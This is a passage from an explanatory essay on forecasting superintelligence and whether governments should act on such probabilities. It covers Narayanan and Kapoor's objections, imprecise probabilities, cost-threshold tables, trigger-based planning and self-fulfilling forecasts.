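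Questions about superintelligence are also harder to forecast because they often include conditions such as "no deliberate slowdown". According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there told him that AI was probably still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions. They are now testing AI on a computer strategy game, which they can replay from the same point after changing one thing to see its effect.

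## Whether to state a number, and how to act on one

Surveys, simulations and AI systems now produce estimates of the probability of superintelligence. Researchers disagree about whether governments should act on these numbers. The best-known argument against doing so concerns a related event, human extinction caused by AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) accept extinction forecasts as academic work and grant that they may help companies, but argue that such forecasts can't justify public policy.

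### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can defend a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. She can count how often similar things have happened, derive the number from a model there is good reason to trust, or ask people to rely on her judgement. They argue that none of these works for the probability of extinction.

Nothing like extinction by AI has ever happened, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents are all too different from it to give us a probability. They add that we can learn nothing from such cases about whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI. That claim seems too strong. Choosing a reference class is a problem for superintelligence too, but forecasters also have years of measurements of AI progress, while they have no comparable record for extinction.

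Scientists have a trustworthy model for estimating the risk from asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts, from which they can extrapolate the frequency of large ones, and data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to ruin harvests worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor find no comparable theory for AI, and their objection applies almost unchanged to superintelligence. Forecasters can check their models against a few years of data, but those data don't cover the step from automated AI research to superintelligence.

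That leaves judgement, and people's judgements about extinction differ widely. In the persuasion tournament of 2022, the middle half of AI experts' estimates for extinction by AI before 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster said 0.38%. The wording of the question can matter even more. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal reports that the college graduates in the survey mentioned earlier gave a median for extinction by AI of 2% under one wording and 1 in 30 million under the other. Estimates for superintelligence also vary widely, but many are in the tens of percent. If the right answer is 20%, nobody can overestimate it by more than a factor of five, although they can underestimate it by any amount.

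Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record can't justify trusting someone's judgement about rare events. They imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event but never gives a probability below 1%. Telling her apart from a perfect forecaster would take about a hundred million forecasts under a common scoring rule based on logarithms, and about a trillion under the Brier score. She could therefore exaggerate one-in-a-million risks ten-thousandfold without anyone noticing.

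This objection is much weaker for more likely events. By the same reasoning, a forecaster who never said less than 20% would stand out after roughly a thousand forecasts under the first rule and ten thousand or more under the second. But those forecasts would be about short-term events, and accuracy on these has so far provided little evidence about whose long-term forecasts are right.

Narayanan and Kapoor's final premise is that a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Officials who impose a restrictive policy therefore need to give an explanation as well as a probability. This applies to a ban on releasing open AI models, whether the government cites extinction or superintelligence, but hardly to hiring experts who can test AI.

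They do see a role for forecasts of AI milestones, where people can build up a relevant record. They cite a Metaculus question on which more than 1,300 forecasters collectively gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. They write that if they believed that forecast, they would want governments to make a safe transition to AGI a global priority. But they accept the 96% only for the event as Metaculus defined it, which was success in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. So their argument allows some uses of a probability of superintelligence, but only with a clearer definition and better evidence than forecasters have offered so far.

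### Why state one anyway

People who avoid numbers still make predictions. They call an event "unlikely" or a risk "negligible", and different listeners take these words to mean very different probabilities. Numbers make it easier to compare beliefs and hold forecasters to account.

Stated probabilities can also show where two people disagree. Suppose Carla gives superintelligence by 2040 a 1% chance and Dev gives it 40%. If AI ran a company's research for a month without help, Carla would raise her estimate to 10% and Dev would raise his to 45%. Dev's estimate would hardly change because he already thinks this event is 80% likely, while Carla gives it a 5% chance. They now know that they disagree about whether it will happen, and they can watch for it.

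A series of estimates can be informative even when each one is a guess. In mid-December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The figure rose to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, thirteen days before the invasion.

But people can misunderstand numbers too. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. They would have used that word only for a figure about a thousand times lower.

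Defenders of rough estimates say that a guess still contains information. Someone who has never looked up the population of Tanzania knows that it is between ten and a trillion. titotal accepts this but warns that a made-up number will probably be a poor one, and that people should keep track of which figures come from data. Trying not to sound overconfident can also produce bad estimates. A person who knows nothing about volcanoes might give a 5% chance of a giant eruption of the Yellowstone supervolcano within 50 years, because 1% sounds overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. Not knowing much about superintelligence is therefore no reason to give it a middling probability.

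A government that refuses to state a number still has to decide what to do. If it rejects a precaution that would be worthwhile at any probability above 2%, it is acting as though the probability were 2% or lower. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay similarly asked how they can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary if the forecasts are so unreliable. They answer in part by placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit freedom. This rule is consistent but assumes that imposing a needless restriction is a worse mistake than failing to impose a necessary one. They also recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, to which the reader replied that policies should also work well if the risk is high.

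Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, strongly disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the risk but has more sympathy for their standards than most people who share her worries do. She compares science to a court, which excludes rumours even when they are informative. Such rules make science slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide would warm the planet, probably about eighty years before scientists came close to a consensus. But the rules also let people with different starting beliefs agree on facts. If governments relaxed them, Cotra would expect vaccine bans and other harmful policies sooner than careful regulation of AI.

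Cotra also thinks these standards have a serious chance of getting people killed, because AI changes faster than scientists can study it. In 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which AI tools from early that year made experienced programmers slightly slower. When METR tried to study tools from late 2025, the design failed because participants were so unwilling to work without AI that they dropped out or changed which tasks they did. Cotra still hopes that scientists can agree on enough to support serious technical standards in time. Her argument gives governments a reason to fund faster research, but it doesn't cover what they should do if they must decide before the results arrive.

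### What a stated 20% can mean

A probability of 20% can mean that $20 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if superintelligence arrives by a chosen date. Real bets of this kind would be hard to interpret, because nobody knows what $100 would be worth after superintelligence arrived.

A 20% estimate can also mean that the event happened in a fifth of a model's simulations. That figure still needs the correction Ord and colleagues proposed for the chance that the model is wrong.

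A number may also summarise a range of opinion. A panel split evenly between 1% and 39% has an average of 20%, even if none of its members would bet at those odds. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, uses a number in a similar way in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (TIME, October 2026). He writes that there is about a 50% chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone, but says he isn't claiming precision. He uses the figure to express that several basic debates about AI's future and safety are unresolved. It would be a mistake to enter it into a calculation as if he had measured it, or to read it as his probability that superintelligence will arrive.

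### A range in place of a number

Some philosophers think that weak evidence doesn't justify any single number. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, the economist John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that we can't give every probability a numerical value. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) gives an example in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems arbitrary.

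The theory of imprecise probability replaces the single number with a set of probabilities that the evidence doesn't rule out. A forecaster might say that her probability of superintelligence by 2040 runs from 10% to 80%, without averaging these figures or treating some as more likely than others.

The main advantage of using a set of probabilities is that it can distinguish strong evidence from almost none. Suppose one coin has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and another has never been tossed and may be biased. A forecaster who must give one number will probably say 50% for both. With sets, she can say exactly 50% for the first and anything from 0 to 100% for the second. Similarly, two reports might both give superintelligence a 20% probability, one based on a well-tested trend and the other on a guess, and only a range would show the difference.

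A set of probabilities can also preserve disagreement that an average would distort. Suppose one expert gives each of two independent steps a 1/3 chance of success, and another gives each a 2/3 chance. The average for each step is 1/2, which implies a 25% chance that both succeed if the steps are independent. But the experts' own probabilities that both succeed are 1/9 and 4/9, which average about 28%. Averaging the experts' probabilities therefore makes the steps dependent, although both experts considered them independent.

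Each member of the imaginary committee updates on evidence using Bayes' rule. Suppose their probabilities range from 1% to 60%. Evidence that is ten times as likely if superintelligence is coming as if it isn't would move the range to between 9% and 94%, which is wider than before. Evidence that is a thousand times as likely would instead move the original range to between 91% and 99.9%. But a range from 0 to 100% never narrows, whatever the evidence, so someone who starts with that range because they claim to know nothing can't learn from evidence.

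The main difficulty with giving a range is deciding how to act on it. Elga imagines two bets, offered one after the other. In a version about superintelligence, Bet A loses $10 if it arrives by 2040 and wins $15 if it doesn't, while Bet B wins $15 if it arrives by then and loses $10 if it doesn't. For a forecaster whose range is 10 to 80%, the expected result is between a $5 loss and a $12.50 gain for Bet A, and between a $7.50 loss and a $10 gain for Bet B. Accepting both bets guarantees a gain of $5, so refusing both is foolish. Yet her range seems to allow her to refuse both, because neither bet is clearly good or bad on its own.

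She could avoid this by always using the middle of her range, 45%. Elga objects that if a ticket paid $100 when the event happened, she would then value it at exactly $45, which is odd if the evidence is too weak to support a precise probability.

Elga concludes that a perfectly rational person always has exact probabilities. Other philosophers found decision rules that work with probability ranges and forbid refusing both bets, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) reports that Elga acknowledged this in a correction. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that his assumptions about rational choice are too strong, and that someone with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. They think a rule can legitimately permit refusing both bets, and they point out that rules that forbid it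 give strange answers to other problems.

A government can partly address this problem by assessing programmes together. If one agency considers a programme that helps only if superintelligence comes soon, and another considers one that helps only if it doesn't, each might reasonably decline. An official who looked at both could see that adopting them together would guarantee a gain. But this doesn't help with a single decision that is right at one end of the range of probabilities and wrong at the other.

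### When the disagreement matters

Suppose a precaution costs C and prevents a loss of L that would otherwise follow if superintelligence arrived by a certain date. If p is the probability that it arrives by then, the precaution is worthwhile when

p × L > C, or p > C / L

If the precaution costs 1 and the loss is 50, the precaution is worth taking when the probability of the loss is above 2%. The table compares forecasters who give probabilities of 20% and 50%, roughly the gap between Erdil and Kokotajlo.

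| Cost of the precaution | Pays above | Expected gain at 20% | Expected gain at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 9 | 24 |
| 5 | 10% | 5 | 20 |
| 15 | 30% | −5 | 10 |
| 30 | 60% | −20 | −5 |

The two forecasters agree to buy the cheap precautions and to reject the most expensive one. They disagree only about the precaution that costs 15, because the probability needed to justify it lies between their estimates. More research into whether the probability is 20% or 50% would not change the other three decisions. Someone who estimated 1% would reject even the cheapest precaution.

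The example assumes that the loss is certain once superintelligence arrives. If the chance of that loss is only one in ten, the expected loss given arrival is 5 instead of 50. The cheapest precaution is then worth taking only if the probability of arrival is above 20%, and one that costs 15 is never worth taking. An imperfect precaution also raises the threshold. One that costs 15 and prevents half of the original loss is worth taking only above 60%, so both forecasters would reject it. Two people who agree about when superintelligence will arrive can still disagree about policy, because they expect different consequences or have different confidence in the remedy.

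A very large loss, by contrast, can justify a precaution even at a very low probability. If L is 5,000, a precaution that costs 15 is worth taking at any probability above 0.3%, and if L is infinite, it is worth taking at any probability above zero. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs anything they would give up for it. They fear that a weakly supported estimate of 1% could justify drastic measures such as stopping AI development. The formula doesn't determine how much weight to give such extreme losses, but it does show when the decision depends almost entirely on the size of the loss rather than the forecast.

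### Planning for several futures

Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments use forecasts to structure scenarios instead of planning around one best estimate. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because such a war is plausible, would have serious consequences and takes a long time to prepare for. Governments could likewise prepare for AI that arrives early, late or by an unexpected route.

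Some measures are useful in every scenario, such as hiring technical experts and building the capacity to test AI models. For other measures, Sarma and colleagues suggest matching the response to the evidence. Security measures should be based on what AI can do in a laboratory, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Governments can wait until they observe job losses before helping workers, but they need to set up the programmes in advance.

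They also want clear triggers for reassessment. For example, governments should revise plans that assume a late arrival if AI completes several-week software projects on its own or substantially automates more than half of AI research. They warn against treating such triggers as automatic, since AI has already passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable without any dramatic change in policy.

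The value of waiting for a trigger depends on how often the trigger works in time. In the earlier example, the precaution costs 15 and prevents a loss of 50. We now also assume that the trigger never gives a false alarm and that the precaution works just as well if taken later.

| Policy | Expected total cost at 20% | Expected total cost at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 15 | 15 |
| Wait; trigger always comes in time | 3 | 7.5 |
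| Wait; trigger comes in time 80% of the time | 4.4 | 11 |
| Wait; trigger comes in time half the time | 6.5 | 16.3 |
| Never act | 10 | 25 |

The forecaster at 20% should always wait, while the one at 50% should wait only if the trigger has at least a 57% chance of coming in time. A reliable trigger would therefore end their disagreement about whether to wait, and both would gain from a cheap investment in better monitoring.

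Current AI progress makes that reliability doubtful. If AI's time horizon on METR's tasks keeps doubling at its present rate, it will pass two working weeks in less than six months, and few governments can draft and pass a law that quickly. The trigger is also vague. Some people might say AI already met it by translating a 500,000-line program, depending on how much help the AI had. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that if the shortest credible forecasts are right, much of the preparation they recommend may come too late, and they take this as a reason to start immediately.

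Irving goes further and expects the fundamental disagreements about AI to stay open until it is too late to change course. According to a podcast summary by Reed, he thinks superintelligence could arrive in as little as two to three years, but could also take 10 to 20. He is most uncertain about whether AI will remain much better at tasks with easily checked answers than at work that needs judgement and long-term planning. If that question is still open when superintelligence arrives, a trigger for action that depends on the answer would come too late.

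Irving therefore wants to pause AI development now. His argument is a good reason not to wait for certainty, but it doesn't by itself justify a pause. A pause could have serious drawbacks, so the case for it depends on how large the risk is and whether a pause would work. Sarma and colleagues note that people can defend almost any precaution by pointing to a possible catastrophe. The harms of acting too early, such as rules that favour large companies or research that nobody pursues, are harder to see than a disaster.

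### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast of superintelligence can influence the outcome it predicts, because it can change how much companies invest, where researchers work and what governments regulate. Sarma and colleagues compare this to Moore's Law, which began as an observation about how quickly computer chips were improving. Gordon Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". The industry came to use it as a shared plan, and companies feared falling behind if they missed the pace.

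Forecasts can also prevent what they predict. Imagine that superintelligence by 2035 has a 50% chance if nobody is worried, and that every ten points in a widely believed forecast lead to enough regulation to reduce the true chance by five points. If forecasters say 50%, the true chance falls to 25%. If they then correct their forecast to 25%, regulators relax and the true chance rises to 37.5%. The only forecast that remains accurate after people react to it is the solution of

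p = 50% − p / 2

which is 33%. With investment instead of regulation, a higher forecast would raise the true chance. Real forecasters don't know how strongly people will react, or even which reaction will be stronger.

This makes it hard to learn from the outcome. If a warning leads to strict limits and superintelligence doesn't arrive, the forecaster may look wrong even though the warning worked. It can also mislead officials who treat the forecast as a measure of how much effort is needed. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gives the example of an asteroid on course for Earth. If everyone expects a mission to deflect it, the chance of impact may be close to zero, but it would be absurd to cancel the mission for that reason.

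Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts, which estimate what would happen under different policies, such as with and without new limits on AI. Officials could then see what difference forecasters expect the limits to make, which they couldn't learn from a single overall figure. But at most one of the two conditions will come true, so nobody can check the other forecast.
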